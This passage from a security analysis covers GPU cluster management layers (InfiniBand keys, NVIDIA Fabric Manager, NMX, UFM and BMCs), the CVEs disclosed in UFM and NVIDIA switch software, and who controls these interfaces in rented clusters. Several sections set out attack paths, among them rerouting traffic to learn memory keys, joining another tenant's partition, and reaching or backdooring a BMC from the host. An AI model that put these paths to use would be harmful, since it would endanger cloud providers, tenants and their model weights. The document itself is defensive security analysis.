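A bare-metal tenant can also try to run its own subnet manager. Oracle warns that, without protection, any host could in theory send management packets that reprogram parts of the network. Since the subnet manager sets addresses, routes and partition membership, an attacker who took over its role could disconnect servers, reroute traffic or add their own adapter to another tenant's partition.

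InfiniBand has several other keys, most of which protect the management of the network:

| Key | What it protects |
|---|---|
| Management key (M_Key) | Changes to the settings of a switch or adapter |
| Subnet manager key (SM_Key) | The handover from one subnet manager to another |
| Subnet administration key (SA_Key) | Sensitive requests to the subnet manager's records |
| Memory key (R_Key) | Reading or writing an area of memory through RDMA |

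The management key is the main defence against an unauthorised subnet manager. A device that has one ignores any request to change its settings that doesn't include the key. According to Oracle, most InfiniBand installations use one management key for the whole network, so an attacker who obtained it could reprogram every device. Oracle uses a different key for each device and replaces the keys daily.

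NVIDIA's software can also give each port its own key, but the operator has to enable this. According to NVIDIA's manual, the software calculates each key from the port's identifier and a single key in the configuration. The identifiers aren't secret, so someone who learned the configured key could probably calculate every port's key.

Oracle states in a manual for older InfiniBand switches that a secret management key blocks unauthorised changes but that anyone can still read most information from the devices.

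Oracle also protects its network when the legitimate subnet manager is temporarily absent. Firmware on the tenants' adapters stops their hosts from sending the packets that a subnet manager uses to configure devices. Oracle locks this setting with a private key before it hands over the machine. Tenants can still send other management requests, but Oracle limits the rate of these requests so that a tenant cannot overwhelm the subnet manager.

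All these measures protect the network from outsiders, but they would not stop someone who had taken over the operator's own subnet manager, because it has the keys.

Many operators run the subnet manager as part of UFM, NVIDIA's management product for InfiniBand. Its dashboard shows the network's events, alarms, errors and traffic statistics, and the speed and status of every port. The UFM servers are an attractive target for attackers because they are full members of the default partition and can therefore exchange packets with every machine on the network.

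### What control of each layer allows

The documentation establishes that whoever controls these programs has the following powers:

| Layer | Stopping jobs | Changing which GPUs can exchange data | Observing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric Manager in one server | Stop the software, or restart the service virtual machine | Activate and release partitions | GPUs, partitions, link errors |
| NMX Controller in a rack | Delete a partition, or reboot a switch tray | Create partitions and move GPUs between them | Layout of the rack, health of GPUs and switches |
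| Subnet manager and UFM | Disable ports | Change routes and partition membership | Layout of the network, traffic on each port |

Stopping jobs is the easiest of these, but it would probably also be the most noticeable, since tenants would see their work fail. Observing traffic is much harder to notice. Traffic counters, like a BMC's readings, contain no model data, but they could probably show when a training run started, how many machines it used and when it paused.

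Changing partitions matters most for the security of model weights, because it can create a path between an attacker's GPU and a tenant's. Fabric Manager's programming interface has functions to list, activate and deactivate partitions, but none to read GPU memory. An attacker with access only to this interface could not simply request a copy of the weights.

On a GB200 rack, an attacker who controlled both the NMX Controller and a compute tray could add that tray's GPUs to another tenant's partition. This is an inference from how partitions work, not a documented attack. NVIDIA recommends resetting the GPUs that join a partition, so the tenant's own GPUs might keep their weights in memory. However, NVIDIA's general warning about disruption suggests that the change could interrupt the tenant's jobs.

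Even then, the attacker would have only a path to the tenant's GPUs, because the tenant's driver and IMEX would not have exported any memory to the attacker's machine. The attacker could modify the driver on the compromised tray, but it isn't clear whether the tenant's GPUs would accept a request that their own driver had not approved. NVIDIA offers partitions for tenants with strict security requirements, which suggests that it does not consider driver-level isolation sufficient for them.

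On InfiniBand, memory keys also protect a tenant's GPU memory. A program has to register an area of memory before other machines can reach it through RDMA, and NVIDIA says the hardware silently discards any packet with the wrong memory key. An attacker who joins a tenant's partition therefore still needs the right key to read its GPU memory. But legitimate packets carry the key, so an attacker who changed the routes and captured a tenant's traffic might learn it. The attacker could also read any unencrypted data in that traffic without access to GPU memory.

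For security, the machine a fabric manager runs on can matter more than the fabric manager itself. In bare-metal and vGPU modes, Fabric Manager shares an operating system with the driver that controls the GPUs, so an intruder with administrator rights there could go through the driver without changing a partition. In shared NVSwitch mode on H100 and later servers, the service virtual machine holds the switches but not the tenants' GPUs. The switch trays of a GB200 rack also contain no GPUs, so an intruder there would still have to reach the model weights over the links.

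## Which vulnerabilities have been found in fabric management software?

Between November 2024 and August 2026, NVIDIA disclosed at least six vulnerabilities in UFM, the software that manages a cluster's InfiniBand network, and several more in the operating systems of its switches. The two most serious UFM flaws could let someone without a valid account take over the software. No public CVE appears to be specific to NVIDIA Fabric Manager, the product for NVSwitch. Most of what is known about the disclosed flaws comes from short notices by NVIDIA, so there is much less evidence than for BMC vulnerabilities.

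### The 2024 login flaw in UFM

UFM manages the cluster over InfiniBand, but administrators reach UFM over Ethernet, and CVE-2024-0130 was on the Ethernet side. According to *CVE-2024-0130* (2024), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, an attacker could send a malformed request that UFM did not authenticate properly. The attacker might then gain higher privileges, read or change data, or make UFM unavailable.

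*CVE-2024-0130* (2024), from Croatia's national response team, CERT.hr, gives a flaw in UFM a score of 8.8. The attack is simple and needs no account, but the attacker must be on an "adjacent" network. Someone who took over UFM this way could presumably do whatever its administrators can.

NVIDIA announced CVE-2024-0130, a flaw in its UFM fabric management software, on 26 November 2024 and rated it high severity. *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2024-0130)*, from the South Korean security company AhnLab, lists UFM Enterprise versions 6.15 to 6.17 as affected, along with UFM appliances and the related product CyberAI. Version 6.18.0-5 of UFM Enterprise fixed the flaw in that product.

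The public record doesn't explain the coding error behind the flaw. NVIDIA's *Bug Fixes in This Release* describes it in one sentence, as a "security issue in Ethernet management interface", so other organisations have had to interpret it themselves. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper Authentication in NVIDIA UFM Enterprise, UFM Appliance and UFM CyberAI* (2024) rates the flaw as medium severity but gives code execution as its worst effect, which NVIDIA's description doesn't mention.

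### Five UFM flaws in August 2026

NVIDIA disclosed five more UFM vulnerabilities on 25 August 2026:

| Vulnerability | Part of UFM | What the attacker needs | Possible effects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24170 | Authorization in the web interface | Adjacent network; sources conflict on whether a login is needed | Code execution, higher privileges | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-24169 | Plug-in management | Adjacent network and a low-privileged account | Code execution, higher privileges, information disclosure | 8.0 |
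| CVE-2026-24168 | IBDiagnet, a diagnostic tool for InfiniBand | Adjacent network and an administrator account | Code execution, higher privileges, information disclosure | 6.8 |
| CVE-2026-24167 | User management | Adjacent network and an administrator account | Code execution, higher privileges, information disclosure | 6.8 |
| CVE-2026-24166 | Session management | Local access to the UFM server, but no account privileges | Information disclosure, higher privileges | 5.1 |

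The published description of CVE-2026-24170 doesn't match its score. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026) refers to "an authenticated user", but the score is based on an attacker with no privileges. If the attacker needed even an ordinary account, the CVSS score would be 8.0. NVIDIA puts the flaw in the same category as CVE-2024-0130, improper authentication, and both scores are based on the same assumptions. It is therefore plausible that an attacker needs no account, and operators would be wise to plan for that.

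According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24169* (2026), a user with low privileges could inject code through the interface that manages UFM's plug-ins, which add functions to the software. An attacker could start with the stolen password of an employee who isn't allowed to change the network.

The two flaws that require an administrator account still matter, because a UFM administrator can already rearrange the network but doesn't necessarily control the server UFM runs on. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24167* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an administrator run commands on the underlying system. An intruder might use this to install a program that keeps working after the operator changes the UFM passwords. If the server also runs the subnet manager, the intruder might find the management key that protects the settings of switches and adapters.

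CVE-2026-24166 involves an encryption key that NVIDIA built into UFM Enterprise, much as Supermicro built in the key that protects its BMC passwords. stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Enterprise Hard-Coded Key in Session Mgmt Exposes Privileges* (2026) gives the assumptions behind the severity score but not the score itself, which works out to 5.1. The score is low mainly because the attacker must already be on the UFM server and the attack is complex.

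The records contain no reports of attacks. OpenCVE's entries for the four flaws with the highest scores list no known exploitation. According to the assessments in those entries, attackers could not easily automate an attack, but a successful one would give them total control of the vulnerable component. OpenCVE also shows EPSS scores, which estimate the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Of the four, only the IBDiagnet flaw scores above 1%, at 2.8% in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24168* (2026), although an attacker needs an administrator account to exploit it.

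Operators who kept their software up to date may have had the fix for CVE-2026-24170 before they heard of the flaw. stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Ent Auth Bypass* (2026) lists main releases before 6.24.1-5 and older builds of three long-term-support versions as affected. According to NVIDIA's *Document Revision History* (2026), the manual for 6.25.1 appeared on 2 June and the one for 6.26.1 on 10 August. Based on their version numbers, neither release was affected.

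It isn't clear when NVIDIA learned of the flaws. It reserved their CVE numbers on 21 January 2026, but it also reserved numbers for unrelated switch flaws that day, so it may have set aside a block for future use.

### NVOS and Cumulus Linux

NVOS runs on the NVLink switch trays of GB200 and GB300 racks and on NVIDIA's newest InfiniBand switches, called XDR. NVIDIA has a separate system, Cumulus Linux, for Ethernet switches. Both systems use NVUE, an interface for configuring switches, so a single flaw in NVUE can affect NVLink, InfiniBand and Ethernet.

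A February 2026 bulletin from NVIDIA covered three flaws in NVUE. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-33179* (2026), one of them could let a user with low privileges run a command that the switch should have refused, because privileges were assigned incorrectly. NVIDIA scored this flaw at 8.0. The record lists NVOS for GB200, GB300 and XDR InfiniBand switches and three release lines of Cumulus Linux as affected.

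The other two flaws let a low-privileged user inject commands. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33180* (2026) lists a score of 8.0, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33181* (2026) lists 7.3. Both descriptions mention NVOS and Cumulus Linux but not which switches are affected, so only CVE-2025-33179 is clearly linked to the GB300.

On a rack-scale system, such a flaw could undermine the separation between tenants, because an attacker with a limited account on the switch that runs the NMX Controller might gain enough control to change the partitions. The records list higher privileges as the effect but don't describe anyone testing whether an attacker could then change the partitions.

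NVIDIA published another NVOS flaw, CVE-2026-24185, on 18 August 2026. It affects switches set to accept only cryptographic keys for remote logins, which should make passwords useless to an attacker. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24185 Detail* (2026), an administrator could accidentally enable another way to log in. This is dangerous if the operator has also not changed the default password.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24185* (2026) lists a score of 7.1, which reflects that the attack is complex and requires some privileges. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) links the fixes to the GB300 and to XDR InfiniBand switches, but doesn't list the GB200.

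The August bulletin's other two switch flaws affect only Cumulus Linux. One, CVE-2026-24183, lets a user already on the switch gain higher privileges. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24183* (2026) scores it at 7.8 and lists only version 5.15 as affected.

The other, CVE-2026-24184, can be exploited without an account. Network devices use the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP) to announce themselves to their direct neighbours. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24184* (2026), a crafted announcement could overflow a memory area in the switch's LLDP program and might let the attacker run code. Its score is 7.5, lower than the scores of the UFM login flaws because the attack is more complex.

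An advisory by the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) covers NVIDIA's September 2025 security updates to its switch software, NVOS and Cumulus Linux. In 2024, SecurityWeek reported flaws in the older Mellanox OS and its successor, Onyx.

### What "adjacent network" means

Most of these scores are for attacks launched from an adjacent network. In CVSS, that means either the same local network as the target or a restricted zone, such as an administrative network that staff enter through a VPN.

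Assuming an adjacent attacker lowers the score of CVE-2026-24170 from 9.8 to 8.8, much as it lowers the MegaRAC flaw's score. Analysts can disagree about this assumption. NVIDIA scored CVE-2025-33179 at 8.0 for an adjacent attacker, but Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-33179* (2026) shows that the US National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw at 8.8, assuming that an attack can come from any network.

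The lower score is justified only if the operator's management network is actually separate. If UFM's web page is reachable from the whole company network, any infected office computer can be used to attack it. A firewall or VPN blocks those computers, but not someone who has stolen an administrator's remote access.

An attacker who uses a firmware flaw to run code on one server's BMC may also be able to send requests to UFM or a switch over the shared management network, and could eventually gain control of the whole fabric. The operator can prevent this by dividing the management network and allowing BMCs to communicate only with the tools that manage them.

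The LLDP flaw is different because a separate management network may not stop it. LLDP announcements travel over the cable between a switch and the device plugged into it, even if that cable carries ordinary data. If a tenant rents a whole server connected to a vulnerable Cumulus switch, the tenant might be able to send the malicious announcement from the server's operating system. An operator could probably block this by turning off LLDP on the ports that lead to tenants.

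### NVIDIA Fabric Manager and NVSwitch

None of the titles in NVIDIA's list of security bulletins from January 2018 to March 2025 mentions Fabric Manager for NVSwitch, but a bulletin about something else, such as the GPU driver, could still cover a Fabric Manager flaw. Vulners, a vulnerability database, lists new Fabric Manager packages in an Amazon Linux update linked to several NVIDIA CVEs from May 2026. This doesn't show that any of the flaws was in Fabric Manager, because Amazon may have updated it only because it was updating the driver.

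The NVSwitch hardware that Fabric Manager controls has a published flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* (2025) describes a misconfiguration of the LS10 chip, which NVIDIA's *NVLink Switch Systems Technical Specifications* identifies as an NVSwitch. An attacker could set an unsafe level of debugging access and might interrupt service. This vulnerability belongs to the same category as the two HMC flaws.

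This flaw is less serious than those in UFM. Its score in the database entry *CVE-2025-23302* is 4.2, for a complex attack that requires local access. The score includes no confidentiality impact, so NVIDIA apparently did not expect an attacker to read data through the flaw. It affects versions 1.7.1 and earlier for Hopper systems, and 1.2.0 and earlier for Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300.

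### Flaws in the links

A flaw in a network adapter, a switch chip or the link itself might let an attacker get around the partitions even if UFM and NVOS work correctly. An operator can fix UFM by updating a few servers, but may have to update every adapter or GPU board in the cluster to fix a flaw in the links. A software update may not fix a weakness in the physical design.

NVIDIA credits nine outside researchers, including Xinhao Kong and Danyang Zhuo, with finding three vulnerabilities in its ConnectX network adapters, CVE-2023-0203 to CVE-2023-0205. It published the flaws in April 2023 and rated them medium severity. The adapters connect servers to InfiniBand and fast Ethernet networks, so the flaws were in the equipment that carries the data.

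NVBleed, a 2025 academic paper, examines side channels in NVLink. In a side-channel attack, someone learns about another program from its effects on shared hardware, such as small delays, without breaking into anything or reading the program's data directly. Updating UFM or NVOS would not remove such a leak. Partitions that share no links should limit it, because the attacker would have less shared hardware to observe.

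### How the evidence compares with that for BMCs

BMC researchers have published working attack code, detailed accounts of their methods and scans of tens of thousands of devices. The UFM and NVOS records list a component, a type of mistake and a possible effect, but contain no working attack code, detailed methods or count of vulnerable systems that an attacker could reach.

NVIDIA's bulletin list shows the same imbalance. From January 2018 to March 2025, it includes one bulletin on UFM, which covers one CVE. An October 2020 bulletin on AMI's BMC firmware in NVIDIA's DGX servers covers nine CVEs. The NVIDIA team that later attacked AMI's firmware is credited with finding 20 flaws in DGX A100 systems from 2022 and 13 in the DGX H100 from 2023, but NVIDIA's acknowledgements don't credit it with any in UFM or NVOS.

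As of late August 2026, those acknowledgements also listed no outside finder for CVE-2024-0130, CVE-2026-24170 or the six switch flaws published that year. One entry is missing a digit and could refer to another of the UFM flaws. NVIDIA's staff may have found the rest, or the finders may not have wanted credit. But outsiders have reported flaws in NVIDIA's switch software before. The company credits Marc Dovero with reporting two in Cumulus Linux in 2023, and Cyrille Chatras, of the telecommunications company Orange, with reporting one in Mellanox OS in 2024.

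Access to equipment probably explains part of the difference. A researcher can download BMC firmware from many manufacturers and buy an old server to test it on, but few people outside large companies can experiment on a 72-GPU rack or an InfiniBand cluster. UFM and NVOS also run on far fewer machines than BMC firmware, so criminals have less reason to look for flaws in them. An attacker interested in large AI clusters would have more reason to look.

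The small number of CVEs is weak evidence that this software is secure. Of the 12 flaws in UFM, NVOS and Cumulus Linux from November 2024, February 2026 and August 2026, five are command injections, the type of flaw that gave Eclypsium root access to MegaRAC in 2022. Programmers have long known how to prevent such flaws, which suggests that a closer examination would find more.

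## Who operates these interfaces in a rented cluster?

In most rented clusters, the provider holds the BMC accounts, installs firmware and runs the InfiniBand manager, even if a single customer uses all the GPUs. The main exception is NVIDIA Fabric Manager, which runs on the host in an eight-GPU server, so a tenant who rents the whole server controls it. A developer that wants control of every layer generally has to own the machines.

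The table shows who usually operates these interfaces in five arrangements. Answers marked D come from a provider's or software maker's documentation for at least one product or contract, and those marked I are inferences from how the equipment works.

| Arrangement | BMC accounts | GPU-link manager | InfiniBand manager | Firmware updates | What the tenant can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines from a large cloud | Provider (D) | Provider, unless the virtual machine includes the switches (D) | Provider, if the cloud uses InfiniBand (I) | Provider (D) | Its GPUs, but usually not the switches (D) |
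| Bare-metal servers | Provider (D) | Tenant on an eight-GPU server, provider on a GB200 or GB300 rack (D) | Provider (D) | Provider (D) | The whole host, and the number of its NVLink partition (D) |
| Managed Kubernetes or Slurm cluster | Provider (D) | Tenant chooses the software version, provider repairs the links (D) | Provider (I) | Provider (D) | GPU health, and each machine's place in the network (D) |
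| Whole cluster for one AI developer | Provider (D) | Developer on eight-GPU servers, provider on racks (I) | Provider (I) | Provider, sometimes after the developer has tested them (D) | Depends on the contract, but can include firmware versions and BMC and fabric logs (D) |
| Developer's own machines in someone else's data centre | Developer (I) | Developer (I) | Developer (I) | Developer (I) | Everything except what the data centre's staff do by hand (I) |

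Most of the documentation on who operates these interfaces comes from AWS, from Oracle, and from NVIDIA's guidance for companies that rent out its GPUs. Smaller providers may divide the work differently.

### Virtual machines from a large cloud

A tenant's virtual machine runs on the provider's hypervisor, so the provider controls the host and everything beneath it. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the provider responsible for everything from the host's operating system and virtualization layer down to the physical security of the building. The tenant looks after its own applications.

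AWS builds extra computers called Nitro Cards into its servers. On servers with a BMC, these cards have a private connection to it, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. The main card, the Nitro Controller, also manages the firmware on the server's other components.

AWS operates all this hardware, but says its staff have no technical means of accessing a customer's content on a Nitro machine, and that it logs their use of the interfaces for operating the system. In slides for a confidential computing conference, AWS (2026) adds that its service terms make these limits legally binding, and that the security firm NCC Group affirmed its claims after reviewing the architecture in 2023. That review predates AWS's GB200 machines. The tenant still has no control over the BMC, and relies on AWS's design and on being able to sue if AWS breaks the terms.

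The provider usually runs Fabric Manager too, except in full passthrough mode, where the tenant's virtual machine does.

### Bare-metal servers

The provider has no hypervisor on a bare-metal server, so it needs the BMC to start, stop and recover the machine. AWS's *Passive communications design* says that on these servers the Nitro Controller controls the motherboard through its private BMC connection and a security chip.

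For providers without a system like Nitro, NVIDIA offers NVIDIA Infra Controller. NVIDIA says the program manages Redfish usernames and passwords, controls the servers' power and updates their firmware. In its software guide for cloud providers, NVIDIA says the program also blocks tenants from the BMC and the host's firmware settings. It assigns InfiniBand partition keys through UFM and creates NVLink partitions on GB200 and GB300 racks through NMX Manager. Providers can use a different program, but it needs the same access to do the same job.

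When a customer creates a cluster, Oracle's own control software gives it a new InfiniBand partition key. Each time the customer starts a server, the software adds that server's network adapters to the partition, and it removes them when the customer gives the server back. Oracle also regularly compares its records with the subnet manager's settings. Customers can change which of their servers are in the partition by renting more or fewer, but they cannot edit the partition directly.

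A tenant on a GB200 compute tray can look up the NVLink partition number of each of its GPUs. The tenant can't tell from the number which other GPUs are in the partition, and as the example from NVIDIA showed, the number can be wrong until someone resets the GPUs. A tenant therefore can't rely on the number to confirm that no one else is using the partition.

### Managed Kubernetes and Slurm clusters

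In a managed cluster, the provider also runs some or all of the software that distributes work among the machines, such as Kubernetes for programs packaged in containers or Slurm for queued computing jobs.

NVIDIA's *Inference Provider Platform Requirements on GB300 NVL72 for NCPs* divides responsibilities between an NVIDIA Cloud Partner (NCP), which rents out NVIDIA hardware, and a tenant that rents racks to run AI models for its own customers. The NCP manages the firmware and the BMC. The tenant chooses the GPU driver and Fabric Manager versions, and tests new ones before using them widely.

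If the tenant's software detects errors from a GPU in one of these racks, it stops sending work to that machine and moves existing work elsewhere. It then uses the provider's API to request a restart or repair. The tenant can get a machine restarted this way without a BMC account, and the provider decides which other BMC functions to offer.

The provider labels each machine with its NVLink domain, switch fabric, rack and InfiniBand partition, so the tenant can place work on GPUs with fast connections to one another. The provider can also see what the tenant is running, because NVIDIA requires it to keep an inventory that includes the current workload on each GPU.

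NVIDIA also wants each tenant to have its own Kubernetes control software and its own hosts. This separates the tenants' programs, but the requirement doesn't cover the systems that manage the BMCs.

On AWS, the customer's operating-system image includes some of the link software. AWS's *Use P6e-GB200 UltraServers with Amazon EKS* lists NVIDIA Fabric Manager and the NVLink Subnet Manager among the components of the image for its Kubernetes service. The customer doesn't necessarily control the rack's NVLink partitions, because on a GB200 rack the software that sets them runs on the switch trays. AWS's *Unlocking next generation AI performance with Dynamic Resource Allocation on Amazon EKS* says users of its Kubernetes integration don't have to manage these partitions. The image has a driver for AWS's own network adapter, EFA, and no apparent InfiniBand software.

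Slurm users on AWS have to do more of the setup themselves. They control IMEX, the service for sharing GPU memory between machines, but not the switches beneath it. AWS's tool for building Slurm clusters starts IMEX, but AWS says IMEX also needs a file listing the addresses of the machines that will share memory.

### A whole cluster for one AI developer

NVIDIA develops AI models, including the Nemotron family, and rents clusters from other companies for its cloud service, DGX Cloud. The requirements it publishes for those providers (NVIDIA, 2026) are therefore a detailed public statement by an AI developer about this layer.

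The document requires providers to keep BMCs on a restricted network, isolated from every network tenants can reach, and to allow access only through a hardened intermediate server. Providers must also offer Redfish over an encrypted connection and switch off IPMI. The document has no requirement for BMC accounts.

NVIDIA asks for indirect control instead. Through the provider's programming interface, it must be able to restart a machine, request a replacement and return a machine or rack for maintenance. It must also be able to inspect the firmware versions on the servers and NVLink switch trays, and have at least read-only access to each host's console. Providers must deliver logs from the BMCs, Fabric Manager, UFM and the switches, with 99.95% of the required records available within two minutes.

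Providers may not meet all of these requirements. NVIDIA has automated tests for some and relies on the provider's own assessment, followed by a review, for others. It expects providers to offer the same services to all their customers, so a smaller developer could ask for them too.

Leading AI labs apparently take a stricter approach to the host. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) write in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that these labs take bare-metal clusters and generally give the provider only read-only access to the labs' systems. The authors work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) under the name ClusterMAX. They list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that rent from neoclouds.

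This account comes from SemiAnalysis rather than the labs, and it doesn't specify whether the restriction covers BMCs and fabric managers. If the restriction covers only the host, it protects much less than it seems to, because a provider's engineer with a read-only account on the host but an administrator account on the BMC could still restart the server from another disk.

Some buyers do get access to the management interfaces. SF Compute runs a compute marketplace, and its *Cluster Technical Requirements* say that suppliers must provide BMC access on the GPU servers and on the head nodes, from which administrators run the cluster. If the cluster uses InfiniBand, the supplier must also provide access to UFM. A developer that rents a whole cluster could presumably negotiate similar terms.

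### Machines the developer owns

A developer can buy its own servers and rent only space, power and cooling. It can then set the BMC passwords, run the fabric managers and decide when to install updates, or hire another company to do this.

The head nodes are especially sensitive in such a cluster. NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* tells installers to confirm that the head nodes can reach the BMC networks. An intruder who took over a head node could therefore try to log in to every BMC in the cluster. NVIDIA supplies Base Command Manager and Mission Control for this kind of cluster and intends them mainly for a single tenant.

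Owners may also choose weaker network settings because they have no other tenants to guard against. NVIDIA says UFM offers three security profiles. The one for single-tenant clusters has a basic configuration, while the strictest, for clouds, protects all the management keys and limits how many management requests each machine can send. A developer worried about an intruder on one of its own servers has reason to consider the stricter profile.

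### What "dedicated" covers

A provider that advertises a dedicated cluster usually means that no other customer uses the same GPUs, but the systems that manage those GPUs may serve every customer in the building. NVIDIA presents this sharing as an advantage of Infra Controller. Older tools need a separate installation for each tenant, which becomes harder to maintain as tenants are added, whereas one instance of Infra Controller manages them all. NMX Manager similarly covers many racks, and UFM's cloud profiles are for tenants who share one InfiniBand network.

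Suppose developers A and B each rent 500 servers from the same provider and share no GPUs. One program still stores the Redfish passwords for all 1,000 servers, one UFM installation configures the InfiniBand partitions for both developers, and the engineer on the night shift can restart any machine. Someone who steals that engineer's login to attack A can also attack B, and a flaw in UFM puts both at risk.

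The provider can reduce this risk by giving each engineer access to only one customer's machines, or by building a separate management network and UFM installation for a large customer. NVIDIA requires either physical or logical isolation between tenants, so a provider can meet this requirement with shared equipment.

SemiAnalysis found signs of this sharing when it tested GPU clouds. On one cluster, the provider had left a default InfiniBand partition active and not set a key properly, so a query from the rented machines returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, including names that identified other customers. On another, Nanos and colleagues rented four servers and could find 80 machines on the network, although a partitioning mistake stopped their four from reaching one another. That provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing its usual preparation, so a paying customer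 might not have seen the same faults.

Monitoring systems can be shared too. One provider gave the testers a dashboard that was supposed to show only their own machines, but the access key behind it let them read every tenant's logs and measurements, including GPU use, NVLink traffic and switch readings. The tenants included banks, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The testers covered 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026, but they describe these problems as individual cases and don't give a rate for the industry.

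The provider and tenant can also share administrator access to the hosts. The provider of the cluster with 80 visible machines confirmed that its own key gave administrator access to every host without a password. Someone who stole that key could have entered all the tenant's servers, even if the BMCs had been secure.

### Who else may have access

A reseller adds another company between the developer and the machines. SF Compute's terms require suppliers to provide BMC and UFM access but don't require them to give up their own access, so a customer may depend on two sets of administrators. On the monitoring system with the faulty key, Nanos and colleagues could also see "tenants of tenants", the customers of companies that had rented the GPUs and resold them. Such a customer might have no contract with the company that holds the BMC passwords.

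Some server makers also sell the software that runs a cloud. Supermicro's *SuperCloud Director* works on top of NVIDIA's Infra Controller and handles signing up tenants, allocating GPUs and separating networks. A provider that buys installation or support may create a login to the cluster for Supermicro's engineers, but selling the software doesn't in itself give Supermicro one.

NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, the fabric managers and much of their firmware, is in a similar position. It requires GB300 providers to have a technical specialist available to it and to monitor a shared chat channel, which suggests that its engineers help with difficult faults through the provider's staff. The requirements don't mention permanent NVIDIA accounts on the BMCs, though a provider could open a temporary one during a repair.

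Data-centre staff don't need an account to unplug a server or replace a part. SF Compute requires "remote hands", staff who do physical work on request, to be available at all hours and give a first response within 15 minutes. If the owner of a Supermicro server has kept the factory password, a technician could read it from the sticker on the chassis, connect a laptop to the BMC's port and log in as administrator. A developer that owns its machines faces this risk too, but can prevent this attack by changing the passwords.

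### Why an internet address does not identify the operator

Public registries record which organisation holds each block of internet addresses. For an exposed BMC, that organisation may be an internet provider, the data centre, the cluster's owner or a reseller, and any of them may have left someone else to administer the BMC.

Addresses from inside a cluster are no more helpful. NVIDIA requires providers to let it use private addresses of its choice there, but registries don't assign private ranges to any company, so such an address doesn't identify the tenant or the operator. NVIDIA also treats a block held by the US Department of Defense as a private range. Someone who finds one of these addresses in a log might wrongly conclude that the machine belongs to the US military.

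Researchers cannot always warn the right company. *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Lava notified the operators "it could identify" after its scan. It is also risky to use the name in a registry to decide whether an AI developer is responsible for an exposed BMC.

### The argument over control

Repairs are the first reason to leave this layer to the provider. NVIDIA expects its providers to respond to an outage within 15 minutes at any hour, and to keep working until they have restored service or found a workaround. They would struggle to do that if they first had to ask each tenant for a BMC password. On a GB300 rack, the provider also has to remove a broken machine from the NVLink network without disturbing the others, and NVIDIA advises emptying the whole rack if Fabric Manager keeps crashing.

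Diagnosing InfiniBand faults often requires a view of the whole network. If a link repeatedly fails and recovers, NVIDIA recommends checking UFM's events to see whether the problem is isolated or more widespread. On a shared network, a tenant could do this only if it could see other tenants' links.

A shared network also needs an administrator whom no tenant can overrule, since a tenant with full access to UFM could add its own servers to someone else's partition. Nanos and colleagues consider it bad design to give any tenant access to the BMC network or to configure InfiniBand keys incorrectly. The objection to BMC access is strongest where tenants share a management network or machines later pass to another customer. It is weaker for a developer that rents a physically separate cluster for the hardware's whole working life, because the developer's mistakes would mostly harm itself.

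Providers are also well placed to install patches quickly. NVIDIA tells companies in its early-warning programme about some flaws before publishing them, so that those companies have time to prepare. But Nanos and colleagues found that only a few of the neoclouds they tested tracked security bulletins automatically, and most patched on a monthly or slower cycle. One provider's cluster software was more than two years out of date.

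Tenants can also slow patching. As a tenant, NVIDIA wants the option to postpone ordinary maintenance for at least two weeks, and accepts the risk of using the machines in the meantime. A developer partway through a long training run has a strong reason to wait, even if the update fixes a serious BMC flaw. In an emergency, NVIDIA's requirements allow the provider to shorten the notice to minutes.

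The argument for tenant control is that the developer loses most if someone steals its model, yet the provider's employees hold the passwords. The host's own logs may show little of what those employees do through the BMC. A developer with its own BMC accounts could check the settings, but it would also have to secure and patch thousands of BMCs. The provider's staff would keep the same access unless the provider gave up its accounts.

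NVIDIA's requirements are meant to make the provider's actions visible while the provider keeps the passwords. The provider must record every manual action its staff take that affects the production systems, along with the name of the person who took it. High-risk actions need two authorised people, and the system must enforce this except in an emergency. If the provider confirms a breach, it must tell the tenant within 24 hours and keep the evidence for at least a year.

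With this approach, however, the tenant learns only what the provider's systems report. Delivering the logs quickly protects records from later deletion, but it doesn't help if an intruder has altered the BMC so that it never creates them.

The two-person rule also has a gap, because both people can work for the provider. A developer could ask for one of them to be its own employee, so that nobody at the provider could open a BMC session or change a partition without the developer's approval. That would protect against a dishonest engineer or a single stolen login, but it would delay repairs whenever the developer's employee was slow to answer. The provider would need an exception for emergencies, and the developer would have to check afterwards that each use was for a real emergency.

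## Can a tenant reach the BMC, or leave something behind for the next tenant?

A tenant who rents a whole server can often control its BMC from the operating system, without a BMC password, unless the provider has blocked that access. In 2018, researchers at Eclypsium altered the BMC firmware on a server rented from IBM, returned the machine, and found that the change was still there when they rented it again. IBM then changed how it cleans its servers. Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of that test at a GPU provider, although researchers have since found some of the same weaknesses there.

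BMC access gives a tenant little extra control of the server during the rental, because the tenant already administers the host. But the BMC stays with the server when the tenant leaves, and it connects to a network that tenants are not supposed to reach.

### From the host to its own BMC

According to Moore, the IPMI version of the host interface has no login, so on OpenBMC a tenant who administers the host can use it to create BMC accounts and set their passwords and privileges. Lenovo lets the operator set how much access this interface gives.

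HPE servers have their own internal channel between the host and the BMC. On an iLO4, a program with administrator rights on the host gets full Redfish access through this channel, because the BMC treats access from the host as proof of identity. Moore also read an iLO4's factory password from the host. A tenant who did the same could use the password after the rental ended, if the provider had never changed it and the tenant could still reach the BMC.

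Dell's administration tool required a password over the network but not on the host, where Soler and Waisman used it to retrieve a BMC administrator's password hashes. An attacker on the host could also downgrade a fully patched iDRAC to older firmware without a login, gain root access, hide a program on the BMC and then reinstall the current version.

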